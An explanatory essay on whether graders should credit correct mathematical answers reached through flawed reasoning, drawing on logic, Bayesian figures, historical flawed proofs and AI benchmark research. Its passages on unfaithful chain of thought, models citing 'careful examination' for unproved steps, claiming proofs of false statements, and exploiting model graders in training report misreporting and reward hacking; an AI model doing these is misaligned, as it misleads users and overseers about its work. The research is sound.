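# Grading model-written proofs and derivations: should a correct answer reached through a fallacious argument receive credit?

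## Answers, arguments and flawed steps

A grader can judge both the final answer and the reasoning in a written solution to a mathematical problem. Usually both are right or both are wrong. When only one is right, the grader has to decide which of them earns the marks. This decision matters more now that language models (AI systems that generate text) produce far more mathematics than experts have time to read. For example, striking out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, but the step is invalid because the 6s are digits, not factors. Striking out the 2s in 12/24 also leaves 1/4, but the correct value is 1/2.

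The trick rarely works. Striking out the digit b turns the fraction (10a + b)/(10b + c) into a/c, where a, b and c are digits from 1 to 9. The two fractions are equal only when c(9a + b) = 10ab. Of the 360 fractions of this form smaller than 1, only four satisfy the equation. Weisstein lists them in *Anomalous Cancellation*: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Even these four depend on base ten, since the two-digit trick never works in a prime base such as seven. Yet a pupil who knew only this trick would get full marks on a test whose only question on fractions was 16/64.

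People can also miss an error when the answer is right, even if they know the correct method. In a foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from Haim Shapira, who was teaching probability to engineering students when a problem came out at 16/64. Shapira cancelled the sixes to get 1/4, the correct answer, and nobody in the class commented for more than a minute and a half. This is one anecdote, and the students weren't marking anything, but they could all have reduced the fraction properly.

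### Arguments and their flaws

In logic, an argument is a set of statements, the premises, offered in support of another statement, the conclusion. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* separates deductive arguments, in which true premises are meant to guarantee the conclusion, from inductive ones, in which they are meant only to give some grounds for it. Mathematicians use both, but a proof has to be deductive. If someone tries a formula on the first ten whole numbers and it holds, they have an inductive reason to believe it but not a proof.

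A deductive argument is valid if its premises could not be true while its conclusion was false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument with absurd premises: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. It also gives an invalid argument whose statements were all true in John Paul II's lifetime: every pope lives at the Vatican, John Paul II lives there too, so he must be a pope. This argument is invalid because it has the same form as "all basketballs are round, the Earth is round, therefore the Earth is a basketball". The cancelled sixes are likewise a case of invalid reasoning that reaches a true conclusion. It is therefore a mistake, known as the argument from fallacy, to infer that a conclusion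 is false because the argument for it is bad.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* uses a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it really is. Some fallacies have an invalid form. Others have flaws that their form does not reveal. For instance, an argument that begs the question takes its conclusion as a premise, which makes it valid but useless.

In grading mathematics, the final answer is the number, expression or yes/no verdict that a solution ends with. The derivation is the written chain of steps that the solver gives to support that answer or to prove a theorem. A step is flawed if it is false, does not follow from what comes before it, or lacks the support it needs. A logician could describe the cancelled sixes either as a valid argument from a false rule ("common digits cancel") or as an invalid jump from one fraction to another. The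 difference does not matter for marking, and "flawed step" covers both.

Missing support is the hard part of that definition, because how much support a step needs depends on who is reading. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving Aletheia, a mathematics research agent from Google DeepMind that the team tested on problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Five mathematicians graded its solution to problem 1051. Four passed it, apart from small inaccuracies, and one marked it incorrect. They disagreed over a single deduction, which the model had justified by citing "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". The four found this standard enough, and the fifth found it too loose. Discussion did not settle the disagreement, and the team published the output of a different run.

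### Four combinations of answer and reasoning

An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be good or flawed, which makes four cases. Exercises in reducing a fraction to lowest terms can produce all four.

| | Good reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Divide both parts of 16/64 by 16 and get 1/4 | Strike out the sixes in 16/64 and get 1/4 |
| **Wrong answer** | Misread 16/64 as 16/46, divide both parts by 2 and get 8/23 | Strike out the twos in 12/24 and get 1/4 |

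A right answer that depends on a flawed step is lucky. Suppose a solver simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by dividing the numerator and denominator by 16, and adds that 64 is the only two-digit power of two. The remark is false (16 and 32 are others), but the answer does not depend on it, so the answer is not lucky.

A solver who misreads a problem can give a sound argument for a true conclusion and still not answer the question. In the earlier example, 16/46 really is 8/23, but that isn't what the paper asked for. With schoolchildren this is a copying slip. In research it can be the most common reason that a correct argument fails to answer the question. Of the 200 Aletheia solutions that Feng and colleagues could definitely mark correct or incorrect, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem that Erdős had meant. The other 50 were correct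 under a reading that he did not intend, which often made the problem trivial. Most of the confusion came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. The database of problems defined these terms, but in a place that the agent had not seen.

Some of the misreadings were not the agent's fault. The website had omitted a condition from some problem statements. For problem 75, the website had accurately copied the wording from one of Erdős's own papers, and Aletheia correctly solved the non-trivial problem as written. Outside experts then pointed out that this wording was not the intended one. A grader who fails such a solution penalizes it for a flaw in the problem statement. Whether the reasoning is sound and whether it answers the intended problem are therefore separate checks, and a single mark for correctness combines them.

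### Tasks that ask for an answer, tasks that ask for a proof

How much a grader can learn from the last line of a solution depends on whether the problem asks the solver to find an unknown value or to prove a result it already states.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of benchmarks, which are sets of test problems with a procedure for scoring a model's responses. The suite is pitched at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and it tests answers and proofs separately, with 400 problems that have short answers and 60 that require a full proof. A third part, for testing graders, consists of 1,000 solutions that human experts have already marked.

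A geometry problem from a 2024 selection test for the US team shows how a proof task can become an answer task. The original asks for a proof that a certain angle in a figure built on a triangle is 45°. The new version renames the points and asks for the angle in degrees, divided by three. A solution to the original that ends with "so the angle is 45°" only repeats what the problem already stated. A final answer of 15 to the new version gives the grader some information, though perhaps less than one would hope, because a solver could also get it by measuring a careful drawing with a protractor.

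Luong and colleagues tried to make answers hard to guess. They avoided yes/no questions, which a model can get right half the time by guessing at random. One original problem had the answer "0 if m is odd, 1 if m is even", so they asked instead for the sum over the first 2,025 values of m, which is 1,012. A model is very unlikely to guess that number blindly. The rewording does much less against educated guesses, because a model that spots the odd-even pattern in a few small cases will still get 1,012 without proving the pattern holds.

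The same work includes a real example of a correct answer reached by an educated guess. The problem is to find every strictly increasing function g, taking all real values, such that g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x for every real x. OpenAI's model o3 began reasonably by trying a straight line, g(x) = ax + b. Substituting gives a² − a − 20 = 0 and ab = 0, so a is 5 or −4. Since the function must increase, a is 5, and then b is 0. o3 then gave g(x) = 5x as the unique solution. This is correct, but o3 had checked only straight lines, and the whole difficulty of the problem is in showing that no other kind of function works. Grading against an answer key would count the solution as correct, but according to Luong and colleagues it would earn few points or none in a proof contest.

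In a pure proof task, the final line cannot distinguish valid proofs from flawed ones, because every submission ends with the statement to be proved. Knowing that statement in advance also makes it easy for a solver to beg the question by assuming it partway through. *BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark that asks models to prove false statements, cites earlier tests in which models often wrote convincing but flawed proofs even of true ones. This habit has persisted despite large gains in ability. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the mathematics testing platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof contest, but also that leading models frequently claim to prove false statements made by altering research results. A grader therefore cannot treat reaching the requested conclusion as evidence that the argument is valid.

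People who test AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) make a similar distinction. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of what an agent did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The answer key serves a similar purpose in an answer task, but a proof task has no equivalent because the written argument is all that the problem asked for.

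### What the grade is for

People grade model-written mathematics to measure what a model can do, to certify a result that others will rely on, and to reward a model during training. One score may not suit all three purposes.

When grading is used to measure a model, no single solution matters much, because a benchmark score is an average and can tolerate some marking errors. The proof benchmark of Luong and colleagues includes a model grader, which is a language model that scores solutions, here using a reference solution and marking guidelines. Averaged over 30 problems, its marks closely follow those of human experts, partly because errors on individual solutions cancel out. But averaging cannot correct a benchmark that tests the wrong thing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes this objection to benchmarks that check only final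 answers, because they test whether a model can answer questions but do not examine its inferences. How serious the objection is depends on how often models reach correct answers by luck, which has to be determined by experiment.

Certification is about a particular result, so averages don't help a mathematician who wants to build on a theorem and needs its proof to hold. There is usually no answer key either, because a result with a trusted answer wouldn't need certifying. Someone therefore has to check the derivation, which is slow. Feng and colleagues could not have read outputs on all 700 of the problems they attempted, so they used a model-based verifier to cut the pile to 212 before any human looked. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a proof written in a formal language, can do much of this work. But they cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people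 care about, and the 50 correct solutions to unintended problems suggest that this is not a minor gap.

A grade in training has a more direct effect, because it changes the model. Reinforcement learning makes whatever scored well more likely to happen again, so the grade affects later solutions. The same tools can be used for measurement and training. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a product that the company is now withdrawing, describes the same kinds of grader for both, with scores from 0 to 1 and room for partial credit. It also warns that models in training sometimes learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses, getting high marks from the model grader and poor ones from human experts. In training, a model can learn from a marking error that would only add noise to a benchmark.

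On a benchmark of 400 problems, crediting o3's answer to the functional equation, g(x) = 5x, does little harm if such lucky answers are rare, or at least evenly spread across the models being compared. A mathematician who needs to know that no other function satisfies the equation cannot use the solution, even though its answer is correct. In training, full marks would teach the model that it can stop after trying only straight lines, while a zero would give it no more credit for finding the right function than for finding nothing.

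## What a flawed step shows about the answer

An argument with a flawed step often reaches a wrong answer, but the flaw alone does not establish that the answer is wrong. A grader without an answer key who treats the flaw as proof of a wrong answer has also made a reasoning error.

### The argument from fallacy

Spelled out, the grader's reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The solver supports this answer with this derivation.
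2. The derivation contains a fallacy.
3. Therefore the answer is false.

Fallacy Files' *Fallacy Fallacy*, an entry in an online catalogue of reasoning errors, describes the mistake of inferring that a conclusion is false because an argument for it is fallacious. This inference is invalid, since cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is fallacious but gives the correct answer, 1/4. The entry uses the name only when the argument's mistake is common enough to have a name of its own, and puts other cases under a wider "bad reasons" fallacy. A grader can ignore this distinction because the inference fails in the same way whatever the flaw is.

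A bad argument does not, in general, make its conclusion false, because anyone can write a bad argument for any claim. "All odd numbers are prime, and 91 is odd, so 91 is prime" is a bad argument. So is "no prime ends in 1, and 91 does, so 91 is not prime", because 11 is prime. If bad arguments made their conclusions false, 91 would be neither prime nor not prime. In fact 91 is 7 × 13, so the second argument happens to reach a true conclusion.

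The argument from fallacy is also called the fallacist's fallacy, a name that probably comes from the historian David Hackett Fischer. His book *Historians' Fallacies* (1970) catalogues other historians' errors, and its main part ends with the fallacist's fallacy, an error that people who look for fallacies are prone to make. Fischer uses the term more broadly than is usual, to cover five false beliefs. One is the argument from fallacy, and others are that an argument with one flaw is flawed throughout and that a fallacy is a sign of its author's depravity. His example against the argument from fallacy is an eighteenth-century New England physician who inferred from the story of Noah's three sons that American Indians were of Asian descent. Fischer considers every premise false and the method of inference bad, but accepts the conclusion.

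### Is it a form of denying the antecedent?

Reference works often describe the argument from fallacy as a special case of denying the antecedent. Burke (1994), in *Denying the Antecedent*, gives that fallacy the form "if A, then B; not A; so not B". Godden and Walton (2004), in *Denying the Antecedent as a Legitimate Argumentative Strategy*, explain that it fails because, on the standard reading, "if A, then B" rules out only the case where A is true and B is false. When A is false, B can be true or false.

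The two-line version of the argument from fallacy has no "if" in it, so its error depends on which conditional the grader assumes. The grader may assume "if the derivation is sound, the answer is true", which holds by the definition of soundness. Concluding "the answer is not true" from "the derivation is not sound" then denies the antecedent. If the grader instead assumes "if a derivation is fallacious, its answer is false", the argument is valid but this premise is false.

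A popular formulation is less careful: if P, then Q; P is a fallacious argument; therefore Q is false. P is a statement in the first line but a whole argument in the second. Letting P stand for the solver's premises fixes this, but only when the flaw is a false premise. In the John Paul II example, every premise was true, but the conclusion didn't follow from them. A critic of that argument accepts P and rejects "if P, then Q". The popular formulation therefore describes one way of making the mistake, but it doesn't work as a definition.

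The false rule "if a derivation is fallacious, its answer is false" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if the answer is true, the derivation is not fallacious". A reader asked Fallacy Files about someone who inferred that an argument was good because its conclusion was true, and the site classed this as a logical variant of the same fallacy. The 16/64 example refutes both versions. Graders with an answer key are more likely to make the second mistake, because they know the answer is right before they read the working. Referees without a key are more likely to make the first, the argument from fallacy. Showing that a grader made either mistake does not settle whether the answer is correct. For example, if someone rejects 1/4 for a bad reason, that doesn't make 1/4 correct.

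### A flaw is still evidence

Burke wanted people to be fairer when they accuse others of fallacies. He searched 81 books on logic and fallacies and numerous articles, and found nine real passages cited as examples of denying the antecedent. He thought none of the charges was justified, mainly because the passages made at least as much sense when read as valid arguments with an unstated premise.

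A grader who writes "Step 3 fails, so the answer is wrong" should be read the same way. The grader may mean that step 3 fails and that, on problems like this, a solution with a failed step nearly always ends in a wrong answer. This claim about frequencies might be true. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strongly it can support the conclusion that the answer is wrong.

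Take some invented figures. A model gets 80% of a set of problems right, and flawed steps appear in 20% of its right solutions and 90% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, 800 are right, and 160 of those contain a flaw. The other 200 are wrong, and 180 of those contain a flaw. That makes 340 flawed solutions, of which 160 have the right answer:

P(right | flaw) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.16 / 0.34 ≈ 47%

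Finding a flaw lowers the chance that the answer is right from 80% to slightly below 50%, which is far from showing that the answer is wrong. Of the 660 solutions without a flaw, 640 have the right answer, so finding no flaw raises the chance to about 97%.

The result depends heavily on how often right solutions contain flaws. The table varies that figure and keeps the other two invented figures fixed.

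| Share of right solutions with a flaw | Chance the answer is right, given a flaw | Chance the answer is right, given no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 5% | 18% | 97% |
| 20% | 47% | 97% |
| 60% | 73% | 94% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% |

A flaw proves the answer wrong only in the top row, where the model never writes a flawed step in a solution with a right answer. In the bottom row, flaws are equally common in solutions with right and wrong answers, so a grader who finds one learns nothing about whether the answer is right. A model that reasons well but writes sloppily would be near the bottom. Finding the real figures requires experiments.

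The starting probability also matters. If the model is right only 20% of the time, with flaws in 20% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones as before, a flaw lowers the chance of a right answer to about 5%. A derivation without a flaw raises it only to 67%. If the answer instead matches a key that is correct 99 times in 100, a flaw lowers the chance from 99% to about 96% at the same flaw rates. With a trusted key, a flaw provides almost no evidence about the answer, though it may reveal a lot about the reasoning.

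Some philosophers have tried to defend denying the antecedent as probabilistic reasoning of this sort. Godden and Zenker (2015), in *Denying antecedents and affirming consequents*, reply that the premises do not support the conclusion without additional assumptions, and that the strength of the inference depends on facts outside the argument. In grading, those facts are the two flaw rates and the starting probability. A grader without at least a rough idea of them cannot say how much a flaw should count against the answer.

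The calculation also assumes that the flaws are real. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who taught critical thinking, used to ask students to find fallacies in newspaper articles and political debates. In an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Fallacy Fallacy* (2026), Boudry recalls that the students began to see fallacies everywhere, but that most of these turned out not to be fallacies on closer inspection. When Boudry tried the exercise, clear-cut cases were hard to find, and it was tempting to count weaker ones. This is one teacher's recollection, but a grader told to look for errors may be under similar pressure. Suppose such a grader objects to 80% of flawed solutions and 30% of sound ones. In the invented batch of 1,000, that produces 470 objections, 320 of them to solutions with right answers. An objection from this grader therefore lowers the chance of a right answer only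 from 80% to 68%.

### When an error refutes the answer

These figures average over all kinds of flaw. A grader who has found a particular flaw can usually judge the answer more accurately by working out how the flaw connects to it.

Brent (2021), in *Some instructive mathematical errors*, discusses two claims connected to the same false equation. The equation relates the Riemann zeta function ζ(s), a central object in the study of prime numbers, to P(s), the sum of 1/pˢ over all primes p:

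2/ζ(s) = 2 − 2P(s) + P(s)² − P(2s)

The equation is false, because at s = 2 the left side is about 1.2159 and the right side about 1.2230. Vassilev-Missana had published it as a theorem, and Léo Agélas then used a more general version in a preprint that claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where certain functions equal zero. Agélas had argued from the equation to the hypothesis. Since a false statement can imply a true one, the error doesn't show that the hypothesis is false. Brent wrote that the hypothesis "may be true, but has not been proved".

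Vassilev-Missana's paper also gave a formula for P(s) as an infinite nest of square roots. Brent assumed this formula was correct, replaced s by 2s, squared both sides and arrived back at the false equation. The formula must therefore be false too.

A grader can therefore ask whether the answer, if true, would make the flawed step true as well. In routine calculation it often would. Suppose a solver goes from 3x + 6 = 21 to 3x = 12, and then correctly to x = 4. The false line is equivalent to the answer, so if x were 4, 3x would be 12. But 3x is 15, so the answer is wrong. It could have been right only if another error had cancelled the first, for instance if the solver had divided 12 by 3 and got 5.

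An error in the working is less likely to make the answer wrong when the answer carries less information. Suppose a solver is asked whether 91 is prime and writes "no, because 91 = 7 × 12". The equation is false, but the answer is right because 91 has a different factorization, 7 × 13. If the answer were a ten-digit number instead of a yes or a no, an error in the working would be much more likely to make it wrong.

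A grader can also refute an answer without reading the derivation, by finding a counterexample. Someone might check the first few dozen values of n² + n + 41 and claim that it is prime for every whole number n. At n = 40 it equals 41 × 41, so the claim is false. A counterexample to a step in the derivation shows only that the step is not true in general, and the answer may still be correct.

Some flaws leave the support for the answer intact. Fischer compares arguments to armour. An argument that is a single chain fails when one link fails, but most historians' arguments are more like chain mail, which can fail in places and still hold together unless the break is at a vital point. Mathematical derivations are probably closer to single chains, but they can also contain steps that the proof doesn't need. Suppose a solver shows that 91 is not prime by writing 91 = 7 × 13. A false aside would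 do no harm, like the earlier one about powers of two. If the solver adds that 91 is also divisible by 3, the bad second argument doesn't affect the good one. If the solver first writes 7 × 13 = 81 and then corrects it to 91, no later step uses the false line. In each case the derivation still proves the answer, so a grader who can see this should ignore the average for flawed solutions.

### Kempe, Dehn and Cauchy

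Mathematicians have published flawed proofs of both true and false statements, and it has sometimes taken decades to find out whether a statement was true.

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions with a shared border match. MacTutor's *The four colour theorem* explains the method. Suppose one region is still blank and its neighbours, in order, are red, yellow, green and blue. If no chain of alternating red and green regions joins the red neighbour to the green one, Kempe swaps red and green in the red neighbour and every region connected to it by such a chain. That neighbour turns green, and red becomes free for the blank region. If a chain does join them, it separates the yellow neighbour from the blue one, so the same swap works with yellow and blue.

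Kempe's error was in handling a blank region with five neighbours, which can need two swaps. Either swap works alone, but one can disturb the chain that the other relies on. As *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* recounts, Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that making both swaps at once is not valid in general. He gave a map on which the procedure breaks down. *Snarks from a Kaszonyi perspective* (2013) points out that this map was a counterexample only to Kempe's argument, not to the theorem. Four colours are enough for Heawood's map, but Kempe's method does not reliably find them.

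Kempe reported the error to the London Mathematical Society and said he could not correct it. According to MacTutor, the theorem then became a conjecture again. Heawood proved in the same paper that five colours are always enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, using 1,200 hours of computer time and methods that still relied on Kempe's chains.

Even an accepted proof can leave a point unstated. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) relies on certain map fragments having a technical property that earlier proofs had not addressed explicitly. A computer check confirmed the property for every fragment used in the new work and in an earlier proof by Robertson and colleagues.

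Dehn's lemma is a basic result about three-dimensional spaces. *Structures of Three-Manifolds* states that if a disc in such a space crosses itself in the interior but not along its edge, then there is another disc with the same edge that doesn't cross itself at all. Max Dehn published a faulty proof in 1910. Hellmuth Kneser criticized it in a note added to the printer's proofs of a 1929 paper, according to *Topologie, théorie des groupes et problèmes de décision* (2010), a French study of Dehn's article. In 1948 Christos Papakyriakopoulos sent the Princeton mathematician Ralph Fox another proof, which was also faulty but impressed Fox enough to earn Papakyriakopoulos an invitation to Princeton. Papakyriakopoulos published a correct proof in 1957, almost fifty years after Dehn's.

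Augustin-Louis Cauchy's theorem on sums of functions turned out differently. In 1821 Cauchy stated that when the terms of a convergent series are continuous functions, their sum is continuous too. By 1826 Niels Henrik Abel had pointed out that the theorem "suffers exceptions", as *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) recounts. A standard example is the series

sin x + (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 + …

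Every term is continuous and equals zero at x = 0, so the sum there is zero. But the sum is close to π/2 just to the right of zero and close to −π/2 just to the left. Cauchy returned to the theorem in 1853 and, according to a historian quoted in *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017), admitted a counterexample with a jump of size π.

A series like this refutes the theorem itself, at least as people usually read it, whereas Heawood's map refuted only a proof. A true version needs a stronger condition, such as uniform convergence, which requires that for any margin of error, some fixed number of terms brings the sum within that margin at every x. The sine series does not meet this condition, because it needs more and more terms as x gets closer to zero. *Where did the examples of Abel's continuity theorem go?* (2020) says that the theorem could not be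 corrected until Karl Weierstrass supplied the notion of uniform convergence.

Cauchy's 1821 theorem is usually read as requiring the series to converge at each ordinary number separately. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) reports that the logician Abraham Robinson read it this way and judged it incorrect as stated. But Cauchy also reasoned with infinitesimals, quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number. *Cauchy's continuum* (2011) explains that if the series must also converge at points defined using infinitesimals, examples like Abel's no longer meet the condition. In 1853 Cauchy added the word "always" to the requirement, and historians dispute whether this changed the theorem or only clarified it. A grader faces a similar difficulty on a smaller scale when a problem is ambiguous, as some of Erdős's are, and must settle what an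 answer claims before calling it false.

These cases can't show how often a flawed proof has a true conclusion. Mathematicians mostly try to prove statements they already have good reason to believe, so the conclusions are likely to be true regardless of the proof, and historians study famous theorems more than forgotten errors.

### Unproved and false

Some claims go more than a century without anyone proving or refuting them. Brent gives an example from number theory involving M(x), a running total that depends on the prime factors of the whole numbers up to x. In 1885 Thomas Stieltjes claimed to have a proof that the size of M(x) never exceeds some fixed multiple of √x, but nobody found the proof in his papers after his death. Stieltjes, and later Franz Mertens, also conjectured the stronger statement that the size of M(x) never exceeds √x itself. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved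 the stronger statement in 1985, but that did not disprove the weaker one. Brent wrote in 2021 that most experts believe the weaker one is also false, though nobody had shown it.

Godden and Walton explain how someone can attack an argument without taking a position on its conclusion. They imagine a proponent who argues for a claim C from a premise A. A respondent who denies A and concludes that C is false commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent. But the respondent can legitimately deny A and conclude only that the proponent has not established C. This puts the burden of proof back on the proponent, who can defend A or look for another argument. In their example, a proponent says that capital punishment is justified because it deters murder. A respondent who shows that it does not has removed that justification, but there may be others.

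It can even be reasonable to reject the claim for the time being. Fallacy Files allows this when a claim is improbable, its supporters have the burden of proof and all the common arguments for it are fallacious. A grader who has no answer key and sees a surprising answer with a flawed derivation can reasonably decline to believe the answer. That judgement rests on both the flaw and how unlikely the answer was to begin with, and a better argument could overturn it.

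A grader can refuse marks to a bad proof without any view on whether the result is true. Full marks mean that the solver has established the result, and a serious flaw shows that the solver has not. In an ordinary proof task the result is usually true, because the examiner chose it. If a student gets zero for a flawed proof that an angle is 45°, the zero doesn't imply that the angle is some other size.

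The same applies to a task that asks for an answer, provided the marks are for a justified answer and the solver knows this. That may or may not be a good marking policy, but it doesn't involve an argument from fallacy. The grader commits the fallacy only by marking the answer itself wrong because the derivation is flawed. This is easy to do by accident if the mark sheet offers only "correct" and "incorrect". If the solver later produces a valid derivation of the same answer, a grader who wrote "not proved" can award the marks without withdrawing the earlier comment, but one who wrote "wrong answer" has to withdraw it.

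## The case for crediting the answer alone

Under answer-only scoring, a grader compares the final answer with a key and ignores the derivation. Defenders of this practice argue that checking an answer is quick and gives everyone the same result, while checking reasoning is slow and error-prone. They can hold this view and still think reasoning is important. A tester who worries about lucky answers can choose questions that are hard to get right by luck.

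### A check that anyone can repeat

Marking only the answer can be simple, as it is in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to the instructions to the model, reproduced in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing one earns none. The model is also asked to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation earns no points. The answer is usually a whole number or a formula, and a computer can compare it with the key in seconds.

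Marking arguments takes far more work than checking answers. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes a test of research-level proofs that only four AI systems entered. The organisers paid expert graders, who met at Harvard for two days of intensive review. One person involved called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task".

Even experts can disagree about a proof, partly because a written proof is only a sketch. Lemmata's *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, an essay on AI and mathematics, explains that a proof has to convince mathematicians that all the details could be filled in. Flaws can therefore be subtle, and a missing detail isn't always fatal. The five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051 never agreed on whether one citation was enough.

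Both models and people make mistakes when they grade reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models and 195 people on solutions with right answers and deliberately spoiled reasoning. The models caught between 25.2% and 83.4% of the spoiled solutions. The people caught 74.5%, and they also misjudged about 17% of the sound solutions. A correct answer key would have passed every solution, sound or spoiled, so these figures favour answer-only scoring only where flawed solutions with right answers are rare or harmless.

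Fallacious arguments do no harm when the user needs only the answer and can check it directly. Someone who asks for a route through a maze can trace it, and it doesn't matter how the model found it. Epoch AI has built a second benchmark on this principle, using problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. According to *About FrontierMath*, the benchmark accepts a problem only if a computer can verify the solution, so that nobody has to read an AI-written proof each time. In a commentary there, a mathematician welcomes the restriction because it separates the ability to produce interesting mathematics from the ability to write out the argument in a formal language. An AI system could show the first ability even if people took a long time to understand its methods.

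Many answers can't be checked this way. Substituting g(x) = 5x into the functional equation that o3 solved shows that this function is a solution, but not that it is the only one. An answer key can confirm that there are no others, but only because somebody has already proved it.

### Steps that may not have produced the answer

Another argument for ignoring the derivation is that the model may not have used it to get the answer. Researchers call a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. If it isn't faithful, the written argument may contain a fallacy that played no part in that process.

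In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for mismatches by asking yes/no questions in pairs. For instance, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly said no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. But when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200 tries. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might pass on its own, but together they suggest that the model was inclined to say no and found reasons to fit.

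The team wrote 4,834 such pairs and asked 15 models each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general tendency to answer yes or no on similar questions. The rate ranged from 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Rewording a question can change which facts a model recalls, which may explain some of the mismatch. But in about 18% of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the model changed its argument while citing the same facts. Arcuschin and colleagues stress that most chains of thought are still faithful.

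They also studied correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university competition. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The only such n is 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every n ≥ 2. In a separate chat, the same model judged this step invalid.

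A smaller slip in the same solution better supports the answer-only view. To show that n = 1 works, the model proposed a = 3, b = 3 and c = 2, which makes the left side 15 and the right side 8. But its arithmetic on the same line correctly used b = 2 and c = 3, which makes both sides 12.

The "careful examination" is harder to excuse. An unfaithful text may hide a better argument than the one the model wrote down, but it can just as easily hide a guess or a remembered answer. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones, and on that view a visible flaw is still a reason for doubt.

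Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran a more controlled test by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a correct path and a trace, a log of the steps a standard search algorithm took to find the path. The traces had a strict format, so a program could check every step a trained model wrote. The team then made a second training set by swapping the traces between mazes, so that each maze came with a trace that still looked like a proper search but was of a different maze.

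Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same kind. Training with correct traces raised this to 79.9%, and training with swapped traces raised it to 83.3%, even though none of the swapped-trace model's correct paths came with a valid trace. Swapped traces had a larger advantage in a second group of models, trained on more open mazes and tested on an unfamiliar cave-like type. In that group, models trained on swapped traces solved 95.4%, compared with 62.1% for those trained on correct traces.

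Even models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct path. A trace counted as invalid if it contained even one illegal step. On new mazes like those in training, 97.7% of correct paths had a valid trace. In a separate experiment with less training data, the share was only 51.8% on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training.

The effect also appears outside mazes. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a similar experiment with existing language models from the Llama and Qwen families. Models trained further on incorrect steps with correct answers did better at question answering than those trained on correct steps with the same answers.

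If a grader marked the swapped-trace models on their working, every correct path would get zero even though it leads to the goal. Answer-only scoring is clearly the better policy here. But the researchers had taught these models to write irrelevant steps, so the result doesn't show that the derivations of ordinary models are equally irrelevant. The traces also helped in some way, because models trained without any did far worse, but that benefit didn't depend on the traces being true of the maze.

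Unfaithfulness is a reason not to infer too much about a model's abilities from a bad derivation, but it doesn't help someone who needed the derivation. Whether a proof supports its conclusion depends on the written argument, so an invalid proof fails to support it even if the writer had a better argument in mind.

### Making luck unlikely

The simplest protection against lucky answers is to allow a large number of possible answers. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. That makes 1,000 possibilities, so a blind guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. Someone who guessed blindly on all 15 questions would have about a 1.5% chance of getting at least one right:

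1 − 0.999¹⁵ ≈ 0.015

The chance of getting two or more right is about 1 in 10,000.

This calculation assumes that the guesser has no idea which answers are more likely. In the odd-even problem whose answer was 1,012, the pattern in small cases left only one candidate, so the large range of possible answers didn't make guessing harder. A solver who can narrow the possible answers to eight equally likely candidates has a 12.5% chance of guessing correctly, whether there were originally a thousand possibilities or a billion.

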